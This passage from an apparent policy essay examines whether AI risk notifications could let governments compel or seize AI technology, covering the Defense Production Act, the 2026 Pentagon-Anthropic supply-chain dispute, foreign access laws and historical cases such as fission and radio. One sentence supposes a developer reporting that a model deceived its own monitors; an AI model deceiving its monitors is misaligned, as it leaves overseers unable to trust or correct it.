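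The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, still listed it as proposed in a copy collected in February 2026. Unless this Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

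## Laws that let a government compel an AI company or take its technology

If the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lapses, officials who want a company's model will have to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Several of these powers are broad, but none mentions model weights, and only the laws on excluding risky suppliers have come before the courts in a case about an AI developer. The second premise of the takeover argument, that the state has the means to take the technology or compel the firm to supply it, depends on how broadly these powers can be interpreted.

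### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is still the broadest American law for directing private industry. Presidents have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The Defense Production Act's best-known tool is the priority order, or "rated order", a purchase contract that a company must accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders. The president only has to deem the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The government pays, but the company can't refuse on the grounds that it has already sold its capacity. This power suits computing time well, since cloud companies already sell it to anyone and the government would just be moving ahead of other customers.

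The Act also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which could mean reserving a share of the country's AI chips or data centers for a state project. To control the general civilian market for a material, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control to one year, extendable by up to 180 days.

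Officials can also demand information, as they did under Biden's reporting order. Section 705 allows them to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when they need it to administer the Act. They routinely use this power to survey industry, and Newsroom America listed one survey under the Act in November 2026, covering about 500 manufacturing organizations. This power counts against the first premise of the takeover argument, because a president who has it can ask every frontier developer about its unreleased models without waiting for a notice. Officials ask better questions when they already know something, but they need little prior knowledge to ask a developer about the most capable model it has trained.

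The president holds the Defense Production Act powers and delegates them to departments. An executive order from 2012 gives the Commerce Department authority over most industrial goods and services, and Commerce lets the Pentagon place rated orders. A president can quickly change how these powers are divided, as Trump did for energy in September 2026. His executive order let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

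The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounted. The government can still use the Act to make a company sell, but not to take ownership. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the Act therefore relies on a power that no longer exists.

Whether a priority order could cover a frontier model is uncertain. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, if it doesn't supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. An AI company could try all three exceptions, because a usage policy is arguably a term of sale, a model without its safeguards is arguably an item the company doesn't supply, and an unreleased model is one it makes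 for its own use. But Commerce wrote these exceptions and can direct otherwise, and the statute does not contain them. Willfully disobeying an order carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is too small to matter to an AI company, but executives would take the penalty of up to a year in prison seriously.

Presidents have had little reason to test these questions, because they have mostly used the Act to get more of something that companies were willing to make. The second Trump administration has used it to increase mineral and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In June 2026, Trump used it to rebuild weapon stocks depleted by the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Grabow (2026) complained in a Cato Institute essay, *The Defense Production Act*, that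 presidents of both parties now use it to subsidize favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. Such a broad definition would also help a president who wanted to order an AI company to do something against its will.

The Act needs regular renewal, and its present status is somewhat unclear. It lapsed for some weeks in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended most of it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 funds the government until December 11 and extends a broad range of other authorities, but the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) does not name the Defense Production Act among them. In October, though, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration would use the Act to raise gasoline and diesel output, so the administration evidently treats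 it as in force. Another lapse would not free companies entirely. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* advised that agencies can't award new rated contracts during a lapse but can arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts.

### Powers over suppliers, patents and evidence

The government can also exclude a company's products from government systems as a security risk. The older of two laws that allow this, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traced the law to congressional concern in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Before using the law, the secretary of defense must consult procurement officials, find in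 writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to congressional committees.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering manipulation of a product by "any person". A company challenging an exclusion under the act must file within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, called the law "rarely used".

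Exclusion deprives a company of a large customer, the government, and of other customers who need to keep the government's business. The threat of exclusion can therefore work as compelled cooperation, in which a firm supplies or adapts its technology as the government directs. Exclusion itself is not appropriation, because it gives the state nothing new.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies review patent applications. If they think publication would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, agencies can renew it repeatedly, and thousands are in force. The inventor can claim compensation, including for the government's own use of the invention. The law applies only to inventions in patent applications, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons data as secret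 from the moment someone produces it. AI developers guard their most valuable methods as trade secrets and don't patent model weights, so they can mostly avoid these orders by not applying for patents.

Another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can't get an injunction against the government or its contractors, and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The Pentagon relied on this around 1960 to buy cheap antibiotics from Italy. A similar rule covers copyright. The law is useful for AI only if the government already has the model or knows how to build it. If the Department of Energy held the weights, as S. 2938 would allow, the company probably couldn't stop further copying by suing for infringement. No court has settled whether copyright protects weights.

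Courts can also order a company to help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal judges issue orders "necessary or appropriate" in aid of their jurisdiction. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used it to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple objected that the tool was too dangerous to create and that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech. Two weeks later a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered such a power and had not granted it. The FBI then got into the California phone with outside help and dropped its demand, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

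A demand to remove a model's safeguards would closely resemble the demand to Apple. But the writ has to serve an existing case, usually by helping to carry out a search warrant, so it suits a single investigation much better than a program to acquire a military capability.

### Constitutional limits

In April 1952 President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman could not take the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, in which he argued that a president's power is strongest with Congress's approval, doubtful when Congress is silent and weakest against its will. A president who seized an AI lab by decree could at best argue that Congress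 had been silent, and opponents would point out that Congress had deliberately let the requisition power expire.

However, *Youngstown* restrains presidents acting alone and does not stop Congress from authorizing a seizure. The Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president order goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to supply them, the president can take possession of its plant and run it in return for fair compensation. The Court noted in 1952 that Truman had not met this law's conditions. The law is a doubtful basis for taking over a lab because judges would have to decide whether a model counts as an "article" and a data center as a "plant", but a determined administration could still cite it.

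The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the state take property for public use if it pays "just compensation". This is a serious obstacle to taking a whole company. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Taking a copy of the weights might cost much less, because courts generally measure what the owner has lost. A company that keeps its own copy, its staff and its customers may have trouble proving a large loss if the state uses the other copy quietly. The clause therefore gives a company less protection against losing exclusive control of a capability than against losing ownership.

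In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered trade secrets that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to register its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the agency could owe compensation for using data it had promised to keep confidential. But it owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted when the law already allowed the use in question. A reporting law that specifies how officials can use the reports may therefore weaken a company's claim to compensation, although the Court read that part of the decision more narrowly in 2015. The precedent would matter most under a bill like S. 2938, which makes handing over the weights a condition of selling the model, because weights are much more valuable than a summary of risks.

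An order to change how a model behaves also raises a First Amendment objection. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they allow the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Anthropic trains its models on a written account of the values they should follow, and could argue that an order to retrain one would force the company to express values it rejects. The government would reply that it is buying a tool, which is more persuasive for a model that steers a drone than for one that writes political analysis. No court has decided the question, and an order that set aside contract terms without changing the model would hardly raise it.

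### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest thing to a test of these powers began as a disagreement between Anthropic and the U.S. government, which had been a satisfied customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024 and began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited only a few uses, including "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

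In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company was also concerned that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" would be a weak limit. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

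The Pentagon argued that soldiers can't depend on a product whose maker decides which lawful missions it may serve. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in the negotiations that suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael, a Pentagon negotiator, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made the supporters' case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company is free to criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems can't keep control over lawful military uses.

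This is a reasonable objection to the contract, because elected officials, unlike AI executives, answer for how the military fights. It is a weaker argument for punishing the company, because the Pentagon could have bought another model. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made that point to the appeals court in May.

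Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the ultimatum the same day.

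An order under the Act might have been more likely to succeed than it first seems. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have removed them on paper by overriding some terms of use. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model once it was running on the department's systems. If Claude's training had made it bad at a prohibited task or reluctant to do it, officials would have needed a second order to retrain it, which would have been much more doubtful. Hegseth never issued the first order, so none of this was tested.

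Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a phase-out of up to six months. Formal notice of the designation arrived on March 4, the same morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Quartz reported that Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation.

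Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on both exclusion laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found no evidence of planned sabotage, which 10 U.S.C. 3252 requires, and no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin was also struck that the government had treated the company as essential to national security, by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, only days before Hegseth called it a danger. A government that expected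 sabotage would be unlikely to want to compel more supplies, even from an indispensable supplier.

Anthropic lost one claim in California. It had cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that it had not shown this. *Youngstown*, which may stop a president from taking over a company, is much less help when the government stops buying the company's products on the president's orders.

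The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, citing the risk of judges managing military purchases during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that "manipulate" in the 2018 law requires no bad motive, so a company that shapes how its model behaves can be a risk even if it means well. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that Anthropic trains each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. On free speech, they found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

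Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a means of coercing contractors. Frazier (2026) added in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind don't support the majority's reading. The critics have a point about the consequences, because on this reading nearly any AI company that keeps control over its model's training could qualify for the label, and the Pentagon can choose which ones to exclude.

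Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company's petition said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and the other does not. Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's systems and Pentagon contractors' work on them, but contractors may use Claude elsewhere in their businesses.

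For the second premise, the dispute shows that officials were willing to threaten compulsion and had at least a plausible law to invoke, but chose something else. None of these means got them unrestricted use of Claude, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that there were many other vendors. A government that can buy a close substitute has little need for a legally risky order. If only one company had the capability, excluding it would hurt the Pentagon as much as the company, and the Defense Production Act would look more attractive.

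None of this required a notification duty. Officials knew what Claude could do because they had used it for almost two years, tested each version themselves, and seen it at work in military operations. They learned more this way than they could have from any risk summary sent to California. Selling to the Pentagon probably puts an AI company at greater risk of compulsion than reporting to a regulator does. But the dispute doesn't show what officials would do if they learned of a model they had never used, which is the case the takeover argument is mainly about.

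### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a minister to serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator if a judicial commissioner approves. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to give the state access to data, which can include removing encryption that the company applied. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice. In February 2025, after press reports of a notice covering Apple's encrypted cloud backups, Apple withdrew that feature from new users in Britain. The Act defines operators broadly enough that a chatbot company might qualify, but the power concerns access to communications, and using it to obtain model weights would be hard to justify.

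A 2024 amendment lets ministers require a company to tell them in advance about changes to its service that could reduce the state's access. This notification duty is meant to preserve a power of the state, and it gives officials time to object, or to serve a capability notice, before the change happens. It is closer to what critics fear than any of the AI safety laws, although it protects access to messages rather than to a dangerous technology.

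Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, order help that it can already give, or order it to build a new capability. An order to build a new capability needs the approval of two ministers. The law covers almost any company with an online service that Australians use. It forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", a ban meant to protect other customers' security. This ban might not help an AI developer much, since supplying a single agency with a version of a model without safeguards would leave everyone else's version unchanged. Australian agencies have relied mostly on voluntary requests.

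China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Scholars disagree about how much this clause adds, since the law also says that the cooperation must be in accordance with law. In practice, a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge a demand. Beijing also does not have to rely on this clause. A Chinese official who wanted a model would usually start by talking to the company, and the state has other means as well. The Communist Party has committees inside large firms, state funds hold small stakes with board seats in some of them, and a 2010 mobilization law provides for requisitioning civilian resources.

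Anthropic could fight in public because the press soon learned details of the meeting in which Hegseth threatened it, and he then announced the designation online. A British or Australian company under a secret notice could not have rallied customers, rivals' employees and trade associations as Anthropic did. The quiet takeover that critics worry about would be easier under the British and Australian laws than under the ones Hegseth used.

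### What a notice would add

Suppose an American developer tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that an unreleased model of its own can break into most well-defended networks. The center tells the Pentagon. Officials there want the model, but the company doesn't want to supply it.

A government would probably begin by asking for access or offering a contract. Neither requires a special law, but the government has to know the model exists, so the notice gives it nearly everything it needs at this stage. If the company refuses, the government can turn to its legal powers.

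| Power | What officials could do next | What the notice adds | Available without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand, Defense Production Act | Require test results and details of the model | A specific subject, and a reason to ask | Yes, as a general demand to every lab |
| Priority order | Order access to the model | A known product, and the company's own evidence that it matters to defense | Only for models officials already know of |
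| Allocation | Reserve chips or data centers | An argument for urgency | Yes |
| Supply chain exclusion | Keep the company out of Pentagon systems | Possible evidence of risk | Yes, as Anthropic found |
| Patent secrecy order | Nothing, unless the company has applied for a patent | Little | Yes, for any patent application |
| Use of patents and copyrights | Use or copy what the government already has | Little | Yes |
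| All Writs Act | Nothing, unless there is a court case | Little, unless the notice starts an investigation | Yes, within a case |
| Seizure of the company | Ask Congress, or try the 1948 law | A public argument for an emergency | Yes, on the same weak legal footing |

The priority order depends most on the notice. Under the Act, the president must judge whether an order would promote the national defense, and the developer's notice gives a written reason to think so. But the rule on items made only for a company's own use creates an odd incentive, because a developer that has kept the model entirely to itself has better grounds for refusing an order than one that has sold access to a few trusted customers. Commerce can still direct the company to accept the order, and the company would then have to argue that the statute doesn't cover products it has never offered for sale.

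A notice would help the government less in ordering a developer to change its model. Officials might learn from it that safeguards block the use they want, but this would not strengthen their claim that the Act lets them rewrite a product, and the First Amendment objection would remain. Candor could, however, hurt a developer that the government wants to exclude. A report that a model deceived its own monitors would give the Pentagon a much better reason to call the developer a risk than a quarrel over contract terms would. Exclusion would restrain the military's use of the model, which is roughly what supporters of notification want. Commerce might also restrict foreign access through an export-control letter.

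The legal limits would take effect more slowly than the powers they restrain. Anthropic waited almost four weeks for its first injunction, and its customers were looking for alternatives while it waited. It has been fighting the other designation for nine months. A court can still restore a canceled contract after nine months. But if officials had copied a set of weights in that time, the company could not easily check whether they had obeyed a court order to delete the copy.

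## What governments did when told early about earlier technologies

Legal powers matter only if officials want to use them. The third premise of the takeover argument is that a government that hears of a powerful capability will prefer acquiring it to restraining it. Four well-documented cases test this premise, concerning nuclear fission, long-distance radio, cryptography and software flaws. In each, private people or firms told a state about something powerful before most people knew of it. They had different aims, and the governments' responses ranged from a $2 billion weapons project to a request to see academic papers before publication.

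### Nuclear fission

The British government was the first to hear about the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and it did nothing with it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of it in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. He patented the idea and offered the patent to the British military to keep secret, and the military had accepted it by 1936, according to AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for past cases of early action against technological risks. Katja Grace's study, summarized in MIRI's *New report* (2015), found it unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or to draw the military's attention to it, but the patent did not achieve either aim.

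The discovery of fission became public in January 1939. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep further results secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published papers that spring reporting that a chain reaction was probably possible. The American government had its first warning in March, when George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy and arranged for Enrico Fermi to brief its staff. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of 1945, the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but nothing else came of the meeting.

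Szilard then tried the president. The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein and Szilard, 1939), which only Einstein signed, warned Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs of a new type, and hinted that Germany was already interested. It suggested that he appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments. Einstein and Szilard feared a German bomb and did not ask for restraint, so a president who decided to build an American one would be going further in a direction they had recommended. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, waited until he could explain the letter in person and delivered it on October 11, according to the Library of Congress (2020). Roosevelt replied eight days later that he had convened a board with members from the Army and Navy (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's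 response to Dr. Einstein*).

The board met on October 21, and by November 1 it had reported to Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was a possibility. Very little happened next. The Army and Navy supplied $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, described the uranium committee as badly run and short of resources.

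Better evidence from Britain changed this. In 1940 two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. A British committee checked the idea and concluded in July 1941 that such a bomb was feasible. According to Ord, the head of the American committee filed the report away and did not show it to the scientists until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had responded. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the findings to Roosevelt on October 9, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The government decided that December to expand the work, and within a year it had handed the whole program to the Army. By Ord's figures, it spent $15 million in the three years before it committed itself and $1.8 billion in the three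 years after.

The government made a serious commitment 26 months after the letter. It had formed a small committee in response to a warning that a bomb was possible, and it started the Manhattan Project in response to an estimate of what building one would take. If officials respond to AI in the same way, they will do little when notified that a model has crossed a computing threshold, but they might do more if they receive a detailed test report.

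Roosevelt would almost certainly have learned of fission without Einstein's letter. Five countries began nuclear projects during the war. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein argued that the letter mattered less than most people think. Grace found that the committee it prompted does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American project. Secrecy could also reveal a project. American physicists began withholding their papers in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

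German scientists wrote to their government before Szilard reached Roosevelt. On April 24, 1939, Paul Harteck told the War Ministry that the first country to use the new explosive would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others" (translation from the South African Military History Society). Harteck later explained that pure science got no support in Germany and the War Office had money. *Eine Waffenschmiede* (Walker, 2014) recounts that the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin at the start of the war. This fits the takeover argument better than anything in America in those years, because a military body received a notice and controlled a leading laboratory within months. But Germany never attempted the industrial effort that a bomb required.

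The scientists who had alerted Roosevelt lost influence early. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, the uranium committee excluded foreign-born scientists from membership when it moved to a new research agency in June 1940, in deference to the Army and Navy. Those scientists had been its main scientific support. The Army also refused Einstein a security clearance.

On June 11, 1945, after Germany had surrendered, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The scientists in the group, including Szilard, proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. They thought this would make it easier to reach an international agreement to control such weapons. James Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was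 out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. A panel of senior physicists on the project then rejected a demonstration because they thought no technical test would convince Japan to surrender (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

In July Szilard organized a petition to President Truman that about 70 scientists signed. It went through General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and Truman did not see it before the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Physics Today, Groves had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Stimson stopped him.

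In the panel's answer, eminent physicists took the government's side, so the dispute was not simply between scientists and the state. But the scientists who wanted restraint could only give advice. The Army had the uranium, the factories and the finished weapons, so by then their resignations would have made no difference, even if all of them had quit.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* turned wartime control into a peacetime monopoly. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Section 11, which appears in NSA's *New Laws*, barred patents on inventions useful only for making atomic weapons or their fuel, and revoked existing ones in return for just compensation. Scientists had successfully campaigned against an earlier bill that gave the military more say, according to the National WWII Museum's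 *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The president could still direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes. Congress later loosened the monopoly by letting private companies build nuclear reactors from 1954 and, according to a note to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile, ending the government's blanket ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964.

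The atomic bomb is the strongest support for the third premise, because the state acquired a capability, used it and then shut everyone else out. But the state built the bomb itself, with public money and published science, whereas the takeover argument predicts that the state will take finished AI technology from a firm that reported it.

### Radio

In 1919 General Electric reported a finished technology to the American government. It had spent over $1 million on the Alexanderson alternator, then the best transmitter for sending radio messages across an ocean. British Marconi, whose subsidiary had dominated commercial radio in America before World War I, wanted exclusive use of the alternator and offered about $3 million for 24 of them, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph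 cables, and American officials feared that the sale would let it dominate radio too.

The Navy had run the country's radio stations since April 1917, and had used the war as a reason to buy most of the coastal ones without asking Congress. Its secretary, Josephus Daniels, then asked Congress for a permanent government monopoly on radio. One congressman rebuked him for having already spent public money on creating it, and a House committee unanimously shelved the bill on January 16, 1919, as Howeth recounts.

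On March 29 Owen Young of General Electric wrote to Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, with full details of the proposed sale. The company wanted to sell its machine, and there is no sign that it wanted the Navy to stop the sale. The Navy had already heard about the talks through Stanford Hooper, a radio specialist, and had asked the company to wait until Admiral William Bullard returned from Europe. The letter gave officials more detail about a deal they were already preparing to oppose.

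Bullard and Hooper met the company's directors in New York on April 7 and 8, and the directors voted to drop Marconi. The Navy got what it wanted ten days after Young's letter, without issuing an order or citing a law. Bullard appealed to the directors' patriotism and told Young that President Wilson had taken an interest. According to a later account in Radio Broadcast, a magazine of the time, the company's representatives replied that they had not realized how important the matter was to the nation.

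This left General Electric with an expensive machine and no buyer. The Navy's representatives suggested an American company to operate it. Young thought such a company would fail without a government charter granting it a monopoly, and the Navy helped draft one. Daniels would not commit himself, partly because he still preferred government ownership. General Electric therefore went ahead without the charter. It bought out the British shareholders in Marconi's American subsidiary, who sold reluctantly and suspected that Congress might otherwise ban foreign control of radio stations. In October it incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Only American citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than a fifth of the stock. Bullard attended board meetings to present the government's views, but the government owned no shares.

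This weakens the third premise but does not refute it. Navy officials did exercise restraint over the technology by blocking a sale, but they did so to get it into friendly hands. Congress had refused to let them own it, but a few conversations got them much of what they had wanted from ownership. If something similar happened with a frontier model, there might be no order for anyone to challenge in court.

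The Navy soon regretted part of the arrangement. The state's intervention had concentrated power mostly in a private firm that the Navy could not control. RCA and its partners collected about 2,000 radio patents, according to Radio Broadcast. RCA also refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival communications companies, or to shipowners who did not take its equipment or maintenance service. In January 1921 Hooper complained to Young that RCA's staff were starting to dictate what equipment the Navy could have. The Federal Trade Commission later found that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the industry, as Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported.

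### Cryptography

In the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, already knew more about cryptography than anyone else, so it did not need to acquire the technology. Its problem was that outsiders were becoming skilled in cryptography.

IBM designed a cipher that the National Bureau of Standards wanted to make a national standard, and the NSA examined it before it was adopted. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the agency convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and indirectly helped with part of the internal design. The committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the cipher and that IBM had made the decisions. But a shorter key makes it easier for an agency with enormous computers to try every possible key. Academics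 discovered years later that the internal design resisted a kind of attack that IBM and the NSA had known about and kept secret. Early access therefore seems to have made the cipher stronger against most attackers but weaker against the best-equipped ones, which would have suited the NSA.

Academics were harder to persuade. In 1977 an engineering society, the IEEE, planned a symposium with several important papers on encryption. An NSA employee, who gave only his home address, wrote to warn that the talks might violate arms export law. The society went ahead with the symposium. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend them, and the government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee found the employee had written on his own initiative.

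Other inventors told the government about their work by applying for patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for one on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist. Six months later Davida received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act, and he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle who hoped to sell a cheap voice scrambler also received a secrecy order. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. According to a later U.S. House report, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, so publicity probably helped these inventors more than the law did.

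The NSA then tried milder methods. The National Science Foundation had agreed to show it grant proposals on cryptography, and in 1980 the NSA objected that publishing the results of two of them would seriously harm national security. It suggested that the researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, contact the NSA about funding instead. The foundation funded both projects itself but required the researchers to report results that might need to be classified. That year a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel also looked for a compromise on publication. They rejected compulsory review and recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers when submitting them to journals. By 1982 the NSA had looked at about 46 papers and found problems in two, which it resolved with the authors.

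The NSA would have learned of this research anyway, because the authors were about to publish it. Early copies gave the agency time to object, but it could keep the research secret only if the authors cooperated.

In one sense this is a counterexample to the third premise, because the state heard about a powerful technology repeatedly and did not take it over. But its motive for preferring restraint was hardly comforting, since the NSA wanted to restrain other people in order to protect a capability it already had. Wallerstein listed the government's fears, including that foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA would struggle to break, or would realize how weak their existing codes were. *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency kept working against secure private communications until the mid-1990s. It then began to help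 secure them, although in the 2000s it also promoted an algorithm that its own eavesdroppers could defeat.

Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA, which reviewed the papers, understood the subject. The agency still worried that one "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do great damage. Frontier AI also has few developers, but any new model could do the kind of damage the NSA feared from a single paper.

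### Software flaws

A report of an unpatched software flaw is unusual because it gives the agency receiving it most of what it needs to break into computers. The agency can often write an attack without buying or building much else, and without involving the company that reported the flaw.

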